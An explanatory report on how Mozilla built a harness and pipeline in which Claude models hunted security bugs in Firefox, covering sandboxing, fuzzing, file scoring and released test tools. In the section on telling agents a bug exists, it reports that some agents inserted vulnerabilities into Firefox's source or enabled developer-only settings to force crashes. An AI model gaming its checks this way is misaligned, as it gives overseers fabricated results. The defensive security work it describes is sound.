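# How Mozilla organized AI-driven bug hunting in Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview

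## What did Mozilla describe, and what does a reader need to know first?

On May 7, 2026, three engineers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, published *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, an account of how they had used AI models to find security bugs in Firefox. They were Brian Grinstead, a distinguished engineer on Firefox, Christian Holler, a Firefox tech lead, and Frederik Braun, who manages the Firefox Application Security team. Two weeks earlier, Mozilla had announced that Firefox 150 fixed 271 bugs found by Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs across all of its April releases, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. The engineers wrote the post to explain how they had done it and to persuade other software projects to do the same, so it is partly advocacy.

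Mozilla's team first picked parts of Firefox's source code to search. A program called a harness then gave an AI model a goal (there is a bug in this file, find it) and tools for running Firefox, and kept the model working in a loop until it succeeded or stopped. To succeed, the model had to produce a test case, which is a file, usually a small web page, that reproduces the bug on demand. Mozilla ran many of these searches at once on temporary virtual machines, each aimed at one file. The team then removed duplicates of bugs it already knew about, judged how urgent the rest were, wrote and tested patches, and shipped them in Firefox releases. The pipeline is this whole process, from choosing the code to shipping the fix. Grinstead, Holler and Braun stress that the bug-finding part is "necessary but not sufficient" without the rest of the pipeline.

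### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model not trained specifically for security work, on April 7, 2026. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

An attacker could use that skill as easily as a defender, and Anthropic decided against a general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the program that gave selected organizations access to the model. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Mozilla is not listed as a launch partner. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, the April announcement of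 the 271 fixes, attributes the Firefox team's early access to its "continued collaboration with Anthropic". That collaboration had begun a couple of months before, when Anthropic sent the team bugs that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found.

Since Mythos Preview, Anthropic has released Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, as well as the Claude Fable models, which have more safeguards and are open to the public. Mozilla built its harness while working with Opus 4.6 and swapped in Mythos Preview later. Other models running in the same pipeline also found some of the bugs Mozilla fixed in April.

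### How Firefox contains an attack

A browser has to process the JavaScript, images, fonts and video on any page a user visits, and an attacker may have built any of these to trigger a bug. Firefox's engineers try to remove such bugs, but they assume some will remain, so they designed the browser to limit what an attacker can do with any one bug.

They do this by splitting Firefox into processes, which are separately running programs with separate memory. Mozilla's *Process Model*, part of Firefox's source code documentation, describes the division. The parent process draws the browser's own interface, manages user profiles and launches the other processes. It has no sandbox, so the operating system lets it do whatever an ordinary program can do. Content processes, which load web pages and run their JavaScript, are sandboxed. MozillaWiki's *Security/Sandbox/Process model*, an older, partly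 outdated page, lists the main restrictions: a content process has almost no direct access to files, cannot start new programs, and cannot make the system calls that could compromise the machine.

Firefox also keeps websites apart from one another. As recently as April 2021, it spread all ordinary web pages over eight content processes, so two unrelated sites could share memory. Mozilla's *Introducing Firefox’s new Site Isolation Security Architecture* (2021) describes a newer design that addresses this weakness by giving each site its own process.

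A page still needs things that its content process cannot reach, so the process sends a request to the parent process, which checks the request before granting it. (Engineers call this messaging inter-process communication, or IPC, and the abbreviation appears often in Firefox bug reports.) The sandbox depends on those checks, because if the parent process granted a request it should have refused, an attacker inside a content process could obtain what the sandbox was meant to withhold.

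One of the bugs in the May post is a mild case of this. A content process under an attacker's control could send the parent process any image as browser wallpaper, and the parent would decode it. Decoding an image is normally harmless, but image decoders have had bugs, and the parent process has no sandbox to contain one.

An attacker who wants control of someone's computer usually needs a chain of bugs. The first lets the attacker run code inside a content process, where the sandbox confines it to one site. The second, called a sandbox escape, lets an attacker who controls a content process gain power in the parent process. Operating systems add other obstacles, such as placing a program's memory at unpredictable addresses, and getting past those can take further bugs. Grinstead told Axios in March that one vulnerability, even a serious one, "is not enough to hack Firefox" (*Mozilla fixes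 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI*, 2026).

In an experiment from the same period, Anthropic had Claude write exploits for Firefox bugs. Claude managed a crude exploit in a few cases, but these worked only in a test environment from which the researchers had deliberately removed the sandbox. Anthropic added that sandbox escapes are "not unheard of" and that what Claude had built was a necessary component of a full attack. That is why Mozilla treats each bug as worth fixing even if nobody has combined it with others into a full attack. Mozilla's reports on sandbox escapes assume that the attacker has already taken over a content process by some other means.

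### Memory-safety bugs

Firefox contains decades of C++ code. C++ largely leaves programmers to request blocks of memory, keep track of their addresses, and release them. A memory-safety bug lets a program read or write memory it should not. Sometimes the program reads or writes past the end of a block. In a use-after-free, it releases a block and then keeps using the old address.

A 20-year-old Firefox bug shows how this happens. It involves XSLT, a language for turning XML data into other formats such as web pages. One XSLT function looks things up in a table, and Firefox holds the address of a table entry while it handles a call to that function. If another call begins before the first has finished, Firefox may rebuild the table elsewhere in memory and free the memory that held the old one. When the first call resumes, it uses the old address, which points to memory that no longer belongs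 to the table.

The result depends on what occupies that memory by then. There may be no visible effect, or the page may crash. But an attacker may be able to fill the freed space with data they chose, which Firefox will then use as if it were its own. With further work, the attacker can sometimes use this to make the browser run their code.

Mozilla was early to adopt Rust, a programming language that rules out many mistakes of this kind. But as Mozilla conceded in April, it cannot stop everything to rewrite all its C++ code, and Rust prevents only certain classes of vulnerability. Mozilla therefore still has to find the bugs in the old code.

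### AddressSanitizer and fuzzing

Memory bugs are easy to miss because a program can misuse memory and keep running with no visible problem. AddressSanitizer is a tool that developers build into a test version of a program to catch the misuse as it happens. When the program touches memory it has already freed, AddressSanitizer stops it and prints an error report. The XSLT bug might have no noticeable effect in an ordinary copy of Firefox, but in an AddressSanitizer build it causes a crash and a report describing the cause.

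This gives bug hunters something close to a yes-or-no answer, which is rare in security work. Carlini and colleagues list ease of verification among their reasons for concentrating on memory-safety bugs in their own tests of Mythos Preview. However, the tool reports only invalid uses of memory, and the wallpaper flaw involves none unless there is a second bug in the decoder. The parent process runs its code as written, but that code wrongly trusts the sender.

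AddressSanitizer also needs something to trigger the bug, and for years that has often been fuzzing, automated testing that feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs and watches for crashes. A fuzzer can run day and night without anyone having to guess where the bugs are. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*, from March, describes Firefox as one of the most heavily fuzzed programs.

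Fuzzing still misses bugs, and the bugs in the May post suggest several reasons why. Some need an input that a fuzzer is very unlikely to produce. For example, fuzzers missed a flaw in the layout of HTML tables for years because it appears only when a table has more than 65,535 rows. Other bugs can be reached only after a step that automated tests cannot normally perform, such as a person choosing a color from a color picker. Some depend on timing and appear only when two processes act in an unlucky order. A fuzzer can also run a faulty line of code repeatedly without exposing the fault. Anthropic gives the example of a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, in a line that automated tests had run five million times.

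Fuzzing is particularly weak at finding sandbox escapes. To find one, a tester has to act as a content process that an attacker has already taken over, then work out which messages the parent process will wrongly accept. Grinstead, Holler and Braun call these bugs "notoriously difficult to find with fuzzing", though they report some success with newer fuzzing techniques. Logic errors are also hard to find with fuzzing because a program can make a wrong decision without crashing.

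Finding such bugs has mostly been left to skilled people who read the source code and reason about it. That works, but it is slow, and few people can do it well. Mozilla is interested in AI models because they can read code and guess what might go wrong, as a researcher does, and then test the guess with the tools Mozilla has already built for fuzzing.

### Where the account comes from

The May post is the fullest description of the project, but much of the detail comes from other sources. The March post covers the first round of work, on the bugs that Anthropic sent. The April post, which the software developer Willison (2026) attributes to Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, announces the Mythos results. It is the most optimistic of the three and includes the claim that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively." Mozilla's quarterly newsletters add little. *Firefox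 Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026) reports that the team followed up Anthropic's first reports by finding dozens more bugs itself, and *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) gives the Mythos work one paragraph.

Mozilla also published 12 of the detailed security reports with the May post. It ordinarily keeps such reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. Mozilla says it tried to draw on different parts of the browser, but that the selection was still "somewhat arbitrary". The reports are therefore good evidence of what the models could find, but not of what a typical finding looked like.

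Mozilla did not publish the full harness or its prompts with the post. It only paraphrased the basic instruction in one sentence and said that the team's first prompts resembled ones already public. Mozilla has separately released *Firefox security audit MCP tools*, a software package that lets an AI model run a test case in an AddressSanitizer build of Firefox, compile the browser, and look up entries in Bugzilla, Mozilla's bug tracker. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting models to outside tools.) The package's published list of tools includes no bug-hunting prompts and nothing for choosing which files to search.

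Grinstead gave more details in an interview with Claire Vo, host of the podcast *How I AI*. The interview is available in writing as the episode page, Lenny's Newsletter's *How Claude Mythos found a 15-year-old bug in Mozilla Firefox*, and as a longer write-up by Vo (2026), *How Mozilla Fixed 500 Security Bugs with Claude Mythos*. Several parts of the system that readers may associate with the May post come from this interview instead, including the use of a model to score files by risk, a second AI agent that checks the first one's findings, and a third that drafts patches. The write-up is dated June 21, more than six weeks after the post, and does not include the date Mozilla added each part, so some may be newer than the April fixes. It is also less precise with numbers, and the 500 bugs in its title are the 423 that Mozilla counted.

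## Why did Mozilla build its own system after years of poor AI bug reports?

Mozilla received many useless bug reports from AI models before it got useful ones. People pasted Firefox source code into a chatbot, asked it for a security problem, and sent Mozilla the answer. According to Vo, the Firefox team spent months dealing with these reports, many of which looked convincing at first glance. Mozilla wrote in its May post that only a few months earlier, open source projects had mostly known AI-written security reports as "unwanted slop".

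Poor AI bug reports take far less work to write than to answer. A chatbot can claim in seconds that a function in Firefox contains a use-after-free. To refute that claim, an engineer has to trace the ways the browser can reach the function and work out whether the memory could have been freed by then. A check elsewhere in the code may make the bug impossible, but the engineer has to find that check before closing the report. Ignoring these reports is risky because any of them might describe a flaw that an attacker could use. When a claim is wrong, polished writing makes the problem worse because the error takes longer to spot.

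The maintainers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, ended its bug bounty program in January 2026 because of the burden of poor AI reports, as SC Media reported. (A bug bounty pays outsiders who report security flaws.) Mozilla kept its own bounty, which grew out of one at Netscape and has run for more than two decades. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026), published on March 13, set higher standards for the quality and novelty of reports but left the filing process mostly unchanged. Mozilla's first-quarter newsletter links the changes to the growing volume of AI-assisted reports.

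### Early audits with GPT-4 and Sonnet 3.5

Mozilla's own experiments had run into the same problem. Over the past few years, the team had tried using language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5, to audit high-risk parts of Firefox. The models did static analysis, meaning they read the code without running it, so they could point to a line that looked wrong but could not test whether it could fail.

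Mozilla found some promise in these audits but too many false positives to use them widely. The May post gives no error rate, but Firefox has tens of thousands of source files, so even one false alarm per file would leave engineers with tens of thousands of claims to refute by hand, similar to the reports Mozilla was already tired of receiving. Real findings would be scarce among these claims because years of testing have removed many of the easier bugs.

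### The bugs Anthropic sent

Anthropic came to Firefox because it wanted a harder test for its models. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was close to solving every task in CyberGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities. According to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the company then collected security flaws that Mozilla had already fixed and asked Claude to find them in older versions of the browser. Opus 4.6 reproduced a high percentage, but information about those flaws might have been in its training data, so the researchers could not tell how much of this was skill. They then asked Claude to find unreported bugs in the current version.

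The researchers began with the JavaScript engine, the part of Firefox that runs the code on web pages. It is fairly self-contained, which makes it easy to study separately, and it constantly handles untrusted code. After about twenty minutes, Claude reported a use-after-free bug. One researcher confirmed it on a separate virtual machine with the latest Firefox release, and then two colleagues did too. The team filed the bug in Bugzilla with a description and a proposed patch, which Claude had written and the researchers had checked.

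While they were doing this, Claude found fifty more distinct inputs that crashed the program. Anthropic now had a small version of the maintainers' problem, because Claude could produce crashes much faster than three people could check them.

Mozilla solved this problem by checking the reports itself. One of its researchers contacted Anthropic while Anthropic's team was still sorting through the crashes. "What else do you have? Send us more," Grinstead said, according to a Wall Street Journal account quoted in Slashdot's *How Anthropic's Claude Helped Mozilla Improve Firefox's Security*. After a technical discussion and a few more hand-checked bugs, Mozilla encouraged Anthropic to submit everything in bulk, without validating each finding first or even being confident that each crash mattered for security.

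The request made sense even for a team with too many bad reports, because these reports came with test cases. An engineer could start by running a file to see whether Firefox crashed, instead of debating what the code might do. Mozilla's engineers were also better placed than Anthropic's to judge which crashes were dangerous. Ben Asher and colleagues worried that a finding might be a false positive because of something they had missed about the codebase, and they credit Mozilla with teaching them which kinds of findings were worth sending.

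By the end, Anthropic had scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files and submitted 112 unique reports. Mozilla issued CVEs, the public identifiers for known security flaws, for 22 of the bugs and rated 14 of them high severity. Mozilla did not consider the other 90 to be security bugs, but it had fixed most of them by early March. Some were assertion failures, which happen when a program checks one of its own assumptions and finds it false. These overlapped with what fuzzers usually find, but Mozilla says Claude also found kinds of logic errors that fuzzers had not found.

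About four in five reports therefore had no security rating, which would be a poor record if each had taken days to investigate. Still, the 14 high-severity bugs Claude found in its two-week scan were a lot for Firefox. Mozilla patched 73 bugs rated high or critical in all of 2025, or about 12 every two months.

Mozilla's engineers began landing fixes within hours of the first reports. Grinstead told Axios that Mozilla had mobilized "as sort of an incident response" and brought in several engineering teams to validate the bugs and write patches. Most of the fixes shipped in Firefox 148 on February 24. Axios points out that Mozilla has more resources than many open source projects, and a volunteer project with two or three maintainers could hardly have invited a hundred reports at once.

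### What made the reports believable

The Firefox team told Anthropic that three parts of its submissions had been key to trusting them: minimal test cases, detailed proofs of concept, and candidate patches.

A minimal test case is the smallest input that still triggers the bug. Claude's first crashing input might contain a good deal of code unrelated to the fault, and removing it leaves an engineer much less to read. A proof of concept demonstrates the flaw in enough detail for someone else to follow how it arises and what it does. A candidate patch is a suggested fix. Even if it is wrong, it shows the engineer where the reporter thinks the fault lies. Anthropic included a patch with its first report to help Mozilla find the root cause, and Mozilla wrote its own fixes for the vulnerabilities.

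This was possible only because Claude could run tests as well as read the code. Ben Asher and colleagues found that Claude works best when it can check its own work with a task verifier, which they define as a trusted method of confirming whether an AI agent's output achieves its goal. For a memory-safety bug, the verifier can be an AddressSanitizer build of the browser. Claude guesses that some code is faulty, writes an input that should expose the fault, and runs it. If nothing happens, Claude can revise the input or drop the idea without an engineer having to read about the failed attempt.

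The GPT-4 and Sonnet 3.5 audits had no verifier, so wrong guesses looked much like right ones until a person investigated them. With a verifier, a computer does most of that work, and the file the agent used to confirm a bug can also serve as evidence for the maintainer.

Anthropic uses the same idea for repairs, where a verifier needs at least two checks. One tool tries to trigger the original bug again after the patch, and a separate set of tests looks for regressions, meaning anything the patch accidentally broke. The regression tests are necessary because a patch could stop a crash by disabling the feature that caused it. Ben Asher and colleagues do not promise that a patch that passes both checks is good enough to accept, and they advise maintainers to review it as closely as any patch from an outsider.

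A verifier that detects crashes also can't determine whether a bug affects security. A crash proves that something went wrong in the program, but Anthropic's 90 other bugs had no security rating. Mozilla still needed people to decide which bugs were security problems.

### Building on the fuzzing system

Mozilla had several good reasons to build a harness instead of asking Anthropic to keep scanning, though it did not say outright in its May post why it did so. One was that Firefox probably had many more bugs to find. In March, Mozilla compared the moment to the early days of fuzzing, when a new technique suddenly exposed existing bugs in widely used software. A single two-week scan by an outside company was unlikely to find a whole backlog like that.

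Mozilla also had some reason to hurry. In Anthropic's exploit experiment, Opus 4.6 had turned only two of the bugs into exploits in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000. Ben Asher and colleagues concluded that the model was much better at finding bugs than at exploiting them, which favored defenders. They did not expect this advantage to last very long and urged developers to use the time they had.

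Mozilla's fuzzing infrastructure also already had much of what a task verifier for Firefox would need. A fuzzing system generates inputs, runs them in the browser, detects crashes and sets aside the ones its operators already know about. If a language model writes the inputs, only the first of these steps has to change. After fixing the bugs that Anthropic sent in February, Mozilla built its harness on this infrastructure.

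*Firefox security audit MCP tools*, which Mozilla has released, includes a tool that tests a web page in Firefox by running it through Grizzly, Mozilla's browser fuzzing framework. The tool also filters out familiar crash signatures, such as common hangs when the browser shuts down, so that an agent does not mistake them for new bugs.

Mozilla began with small trials, using Opus 4.6 and prompting the harness to look for sandbox escapes. These are hard to find because the model has to follow what happens across several processes instead of within a single function. Mozilla says the trials found an "impressive amount" of previously unknown vulnerabilities, but the May post does not include a count.

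The engineers watched these early runs live in a terminal and adjusted the prompts and the program's logic as they went. Searching a browser this way is slow, but it made sense while they were developing the harness, because a badly worded instruction wastes only a few minutes when someone is watching a single agent. The same instruction given to hundreds of agents could waste a lot of computing time and bury the team in bad results. Once the harness was working well, they ran many searches in parallel.

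Running more searches meant more bugs to handle, so the team had to connect the harness to the rest of Mozilla's security work. Mozilla thinks other projects may be able to reuse a harness, but each will need a pipeline around it that fits its own code, tools and habits. Mozilla's pipeline took "significant iteration" with the Firefox engineers who received the bugs. An outside company could have supplied the model and perhaps the harness, but would have struggled to supply the pipeline.

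Mozilla says that building the pipeline early helped it find a number of serious bugs with publicly available models before it used Mythos Preview. The dozens of extra bugs in the first-quarter newsletter may include some of these, although the newsletter doesn't include the model's name or the number found with the harness. When Anthropic gave Mozilla access to an early version of Mythos Preview, the team could use it in a system that already worked.

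### Timeline, February to May 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Anthropic sends Mozilla its first Firefox bug from Opus 4.6, then submits the rest in bulk, for a total of 112 reports. |
| February 24 | Mozilla releases Firefox 148, with fixes for most of the reported bugs. |
| Late February to April | Mozilla builds its harness, tries it on sandbox escapes with Opus 4.6, and scales it up. It later adds Mythos Preview. |
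| March 6 | Mozilla and Anthropic publish their accounts of the collaboration. Mozilla says it has started using AI-assisted analysis in its own security work. |
| March 13 | Mozilla announces stricter standards for bug bounty reports. |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview. |
| Week of April 20 | Mozilla releases Firefox 150 and announces that it fixes 271 bugs found by Mythos Preview. |
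| May 7 | Grinstead, Holler and Braun publish their description of the pipeline. |

Some of these dates are approximate. The Wall Street Journal places Anthropic's two-week scan in January, while Mozilla says the bugs arrived in February. Both could be right if the scan began in late January. The dates for the harness are even less precise, because the May post gives the order of the steps but not the day or week.

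Mozilla doesn't say in its April or May post when it first got Mythos Preview. It must have been some time before Firefox 150, since engineers needed to fix and test 271 bugs for that release. Mozilla says the team had been working on AI-found bugs "around the clock" since February. Firefox 148 and 150 came out eight weeks apart, so Mozilla seems to have gone from fixing Anthropic's first reports to shipping hundreds of fixes from its own pipeline in about two months.

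## How did the harness choose code and search it for bugs?

Firefox has tens of millions of lines of code in tens of thousands of files, so Mozilla had to choose where to send its agents. According to the May post, Mozilla tells the system which files and functions to search "based on a mix of human judgement and automated signals". In the June interview, Grinstead described one such signal, a risk score that a language model gives each file. The May post does not mention this scoring, which Mozilla may already have been using or may have added before the interview.

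### Choosing the files

Asking one agent to find bugs in the whole browser fails, and Lenny's Newsletter lists the reasons among the lessons of the interview. One likely reason is that a model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, and Firefox is far too large to fit. The agent would have to pick its own starting points, and would probably stop long before it had read most of the code.

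Searching every file separately is thorough but expensive. Anthropic's scan with Opus 4.6 had found about one vulnerability for every 270 files. At that rate, searching files in random order would take hundreds of searches to find each security bug. Each search can also be long, because the agent may run the browser many times before it finds something or stops. So it makes sense to start with a quick, inexpensive pass that puts the files more likely to contain bugs first.

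Vo describes Mozilla's first pass as a fairly simple prompt. Mozilla asks a model to act as a security expert, explains the kinds of files it will receive, and gives it Mozilla's guidance on classifying security bugs. The files are C++ source code, IPDL files (which define the messages Firefox's processes send one another) and Web IDL files (which define the objects and functions a page's JavaScript can use). The model gives each file two scores, one for how likely it is to contain a memory-safety bug and one for how easily a web page could reach the code.

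Either score alone would be misleading. A file might manage a lot of memory by hand but run only when a developer tests Firefox, so an attacker's web page can't reach it. Another file might run on every page but do almost nothing with memory. Vo's example of a high-ranking file is document.cpp, which is large, complex and directly reachable from web pages.

Vo does not give a formula for combining the scores. ChatPRD's *Use an LLM as a Security Judge to Prioritize Codebase Analysis*, a guide based on the interview, has a template with a scale of 1 to 10, but does not indicate that Mozilla uses the same scale. The guide also warns that a model may rank files by "scary names" instead of what the code does. Mozilla can tolerate some of these mistakes because the scores only set the order of the searches. A bad score may waste a search or delay a useful one, but it cannot create a false bug report.

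Carlini and colleagues used a simpler version of the idea in Anthropic's own tests of Mythos Preview. They asked Claude to rank files from 1 to 5. A file ranked 1 might only define some constants, while a file ranked 5 might process raw data from the internet. They then started with the 5s and worked down.

Mozilla's two questions work best for memory-safety bugs that a web page can trigger directly. They work less well for sandbox escapes, because the faulty code is often in the parent process, which a page can't reach directly. They would also miss a flaw like the wallpaper bug, which involves no memory error of its own. Mozilla found bugs of both kinds, so it presumably chose some targets another way. It may have used the human judgement mentioned in May, or a different set of questions for code that handles messages between processes.

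A ranking based only on the code would also put the same files at the top every time, so Mozilla adjusts it using the results of earlier runs, including whether they found duplicates and how heavily agents have already explored a file. If searches of a file keep producing known bugs, it is probably better to search a different one next. Returning to a file can still be worthwhile, since a model may reason differently the second time, and a newer model may find something that an older one missed.

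Mozilla sometimes ranks functions instead of whole files, according to jc-aiwiki, a website with third-party notes on the interview transcript. This agrees with the May post, which mentions both files and functions as targets.

### From a script to a harness

The first version of Mozilla's harness was little more than a script and a prompt, according to the jc-aiwiki notes. The script ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and told it to read a file and look for a memory-safety bug. Programmers normally work with Claude Code in conversation, but it can also take a single prompt, work by itself and return results that another program can read. Grinstead said a listener could build something similar in an hour.

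Mozilla's later version uses the Claude Agent SDK, a library for controlling the same kind of agent from a larger program. This version gives the agent roughly 8 to 12 tools, including file search, ways to build Firefox, and access to bug records. Grinstead thinks the AI companies' own harnesses are probably the best foundation, because the companies are likely to train their models to work well in them. Mozilla was also adding support for OpenAI's equivalent at the time of the interview.

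The May post gives none of these version details. In it, the engineers wrote that they had watched the early runs in a terminal, which would fit the simple script. They did not say when they moved to the larger harness, so it is unclear how much of the April total came from each version.

### The search loop

A language model can only produce text, so when it writes a request to open a file or run a test, the harness carries out the request and adds the result to what the model reads next. The model can then make another request, and a single search may involve many of these exchanges.

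Mozilla gives the agent a copy of Firefox's source code and tells it to find a security bug in a particular file. The agent reads the file and any other code it needs to understand it, looking for an assumption that might not hold. In the XSLT bug, for example, the code relied on a table staying in place during a function call.

That gives the agent a hypothesis, but it still has to connect the suspicious line to something an attacker controls. It works backward from the code to find how a web page could make Firefox run that line under the wrong conditions. Many suspicious lines turn out to be harmless because no page can reach them or because Firefox has already checked the data. If the agent sees a possible route, it writes an HTML page that should follow that route.

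The harness opens the page in a Firefox build with AddressSanitizer. If the browser crashes, the harness saves the page as a test case. If it doesn't, the agent has to work out why. The page may never have reached the suspicious line, or the object may have stayed in memory longer than the agent expected. The agent can then change the page, reread the code, or try another hypothesis.

Fuzzers also run in a loop, and many use feedback such as which parts of the program an input reached. But they usually make the next input by changing an earlier one more or less at random. A language model can read the code that stopped its last attempt and write a web page meant to get around it.

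Testing sandbox escapes requires a different setup, because an ordinary web page can't act as a hijacked content process. Mozilla therefore lets the model change Firefox's source code for these tests, as long as the changed code runs only in the sandboxed content process. That process simulates a hijacked one, while the parent process, the target of the attack, is unmodified. Mozilla's bug bounty has similar rules for human researchers.

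Other test cases need more than an HTML file, so the agent has to build part of the test environment itself. One of the published bugs required a malicious DNS server. Browsers ask DNS servers for the network addresses of websites, and the agent imitated a malicious one by intercepting Firefox's calls to the system functions that normally contact such a server. For the color picker bug, it patched the picker to imitate a person choosing a color.

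### The legend bug

Grinstead illustrated the loop with a 15-year-old use-after-free bug in Firefox's handling of the legend element, which web developers use to caption a group of form fields.

The legend element is an ordinary part of HTML, but the bug depended on several unusual conditions in distant parts of the browser. Mozilla says these included the limit on recursion depth, which stops a function from calling itself so many times that the program runs out of stack space. They also involved expando properties, which are extra data that a script attaches to an object on the page, and cycle collection, which Firefox uses to find and free groups of unused objects that still refer to one another.

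A programmer could understand each of these separately and still not see how they might combine to cause a crash. Random testing would also struggle. Suppose that each condition appeared independently in one of every thousand pages a fuzzer generated. Only one page in a billion would have all three, and most of those pages would still not combine them in the right way. (The real odds are unknown, and a good fuzzer does better than pure chance.)

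The agent could read the code for all three, but its first 13 test pages failed before the fourteenth produced a crash. Vo takes this as evidence of persistence rather than brilliance, since the agent kept going after a person would usually have stopped. That seems right but incomplete, because the agent could also learn from its failures, and persistence would not have helped if it had been testing a bad hypothesis.

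Grinstead chose this example to show an audience, so it may not be typical. The May post has no figures for how many attempts a successful search usually takes or how often a search finds nothing. It also doesn't identify the model that found the legend bug, and the credit to Claude Mythos comes from the podcast episode's title.

### Why Mozilla tells the agent that a bug exists

Mozilla tells the agent that a file contains a bug, rather than asking whether it does. The May post paraphrases this instruction, and Grinstead gave a version of it in June: "We know there's a security bug in this file." ChatPRD's *Build an AI Agentic Harness for Automated Security Bug Hunting*, another guide based on the interview, calls it a "creative lie".

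The statement is usually untrue, or at least Mozilla has no reason to believe it about any given file. Mozilla starts with riskier files and has used stronger models, so its rate may be much better than the one in 270 in Anthropic's scan. But many of its agents must still be looking for bugs that aren't there.

Mozilla tells the agent that a bug exists to keep it working. If asked whether a file has a bug, the agent could reasonably skim the code, see nothing obvious and answer "no", which would be correct for most files. But it would miss something like the legend bug, which took 14 tests to expose. Once the agent has been told that there is a bug, a failed test is a reason to keep looking.

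Anthropic used a less forceful approach in its own search with Mythos Preview. In a passage quoted in the Substack essay *Phase Shift*, the company says that each attempt ends in a bug report or the conclusion that no bug exists. Anthropic found many vulnerabilities this way, so the lie is evidently not essential. The May post has no measurements of how much the lie helps.

Falsely assuring the model that a bug exists also makes it more likely to describe one that isn't there. An agent that can't report failure has a strong incentive to report success even when it has found nothing. In an ordinary chatbot, this would tend to produce the useless reports that Mozilla was trying to escape. The harness guards against this by requiring a crash rather than accepting a description alone.

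However, an agent can cheat to cause a crash. Grinstead described agents that added a vulnerability to Firefox's source code and then exploited it. Others turned on settings that only developers use. In both cases the browser did crash, so the agent had technically completed its task. Mozilla uses a separate verifier agent to catch this kind of cheating.

An agent working from the assumption that there must be a bug can also waste computing time. It has no natural point at which to stop, so Mozilla needs to limit how long it searches. If an agent reaches that limit without a crash, Mozilla learns that one attempt failed but can't conclude that the file is safe.

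### The tools Mozilla released

*Firefox security audit MCP tools* (fx-audit-mcp) shows how an agent runs these tests. Each of the package's ten tools gives an agent a simple way to do something that would otherwise take several commands.

| Purpose | What the tools do |
|---|---|
| Browser tests | Run a test case in Firefox, or package it with the settings it needs |
| JavaScript tests | Run a script in Firefox's JavaScript engine without opening the browser |
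| Cryptography tests | Run a test of NSS, the library that Firefox uses for secure connections |
| Builds | Compile Firefox or NSS |
| Bugzilla | Search for bugs and fetch their details, comments and attachments |

For a browser test, the agent supplies the contents of a page, and the tool returns whether Firefox crashed, a short message and any crash logs. The package's example sets a 30-second time limit. The tool starts the browser, waits for it, closes it and finds the right log file, so the agent doesn't have to know how. This makes each attempt more reliable and lets the model spend more of its reasoning on the bug.

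The JavaScript tool counts a crash only if the operating system kills the program or a sanitizer reports a problem. Scripts often stop because of ordinary mistakes, such as using a variable that doesn't exist, especially when a model is trying unusual code. The tool doesn't count these as crashes because the engine handles them safely. Besides AddressSanitizer, the tool recognizes UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, which detects operations whose results the C++ language leaves undefined.

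An agent needs the build tools because it sometimes has to change the browser, for example to imitate a hijacked content process. But an agent that can rebuild Firefox can also cheat by putting a bug into it. Similarly, an agent needs the packaging tool to find some real bugs that appear only with particular settings, but it can also use the tool to choose settings that no ordinary user would have. Mozilla can't remove these abilities without losing legitimate findings.

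An agent can use the Bugzilla tools to check whether someone has already reported a crash or to read how engineers fixed a similar one. These tools run on a separate server and need a Bugzilla access key, so a researcher can let an agent test Firefox without giving it access to bug records.

The package is probably close to part of Mozilla's internal harness, but its documentation does not explain the connection. Grinstead discussed the release in the interview, and jc-aiwiki quotes him as saying it happened "just yesterday". The notes also mention a "browser-evaluator" tool in connection with the legend bug, and the package contains a tool with almost the same name. The package lacks the internal harness's file search and verifier agent. Coding agents such as Claude Code can already search files, so a researcher would not need Mozilla's version of that. To reproduce the full system, they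 would have to write the prompts, the file scoring and the verifier.

The tools also work with other models, and the example in the documentation uses Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, instead of Mythos Preview. A program can call the test and build tools directly as Python functions, but it can use the Bugzilla tools only through an MCP server. The release came weeks after the April fixes, so the code may differ from what Mozilla ran that spring.

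### Running many searches at once

Mozilla ran its searches in parallel on temporary virtual machines, which are simulated computers that can share a physical server. The agent on each machine searched one target file and wrote any findings to a bucket, a shared storage area in the cloud. The engineers describe this setup in the May post but don't say how many machines they used, how long each search lasted or what it cost.

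Temporary machines suit this work because bug-hunting agents crash the browser, leave test files behind and sometimes alter Firefox itself. The next search on the same machine might start with a modified browser and report a bug that the previous agent had created. Mozilla can avoid this by deleting the machine and starting a new one. The findings have to go to shared storage because deleting the machine also deletes everything on it.

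The separate target files keep the agents from all looking in the same place. Copies of one model tend to make the same choices, even when they have many options. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. If Mozilla had told hundreds of agents to search wherever they liked, many might have gone straight to the same suspicious function. To avoid this, Anthropic assigned a different file to each agent in its own search with Mythos Preview, according to *Phase Shift*.

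This doesn't remove all duplicates. Each search starts from a target file, but a bug may involve code from several files, as the legend bug did, so two agents that start in different files could find the same bug. Mozilla still has to compare the findings with one another and with known bugs.

Agents that search independently also can't share what they learn. If one agent discovers a useful way to test a component, an agent working on the next file has to rediscover it. Anthropic tested an alternative in which 45 agents searched 15 open source projects together. Each had its own virtual machine, but they could exchange ideas on a forum and check one another's findings. Anthropic compared them with independent agents, each assigned a place to search.

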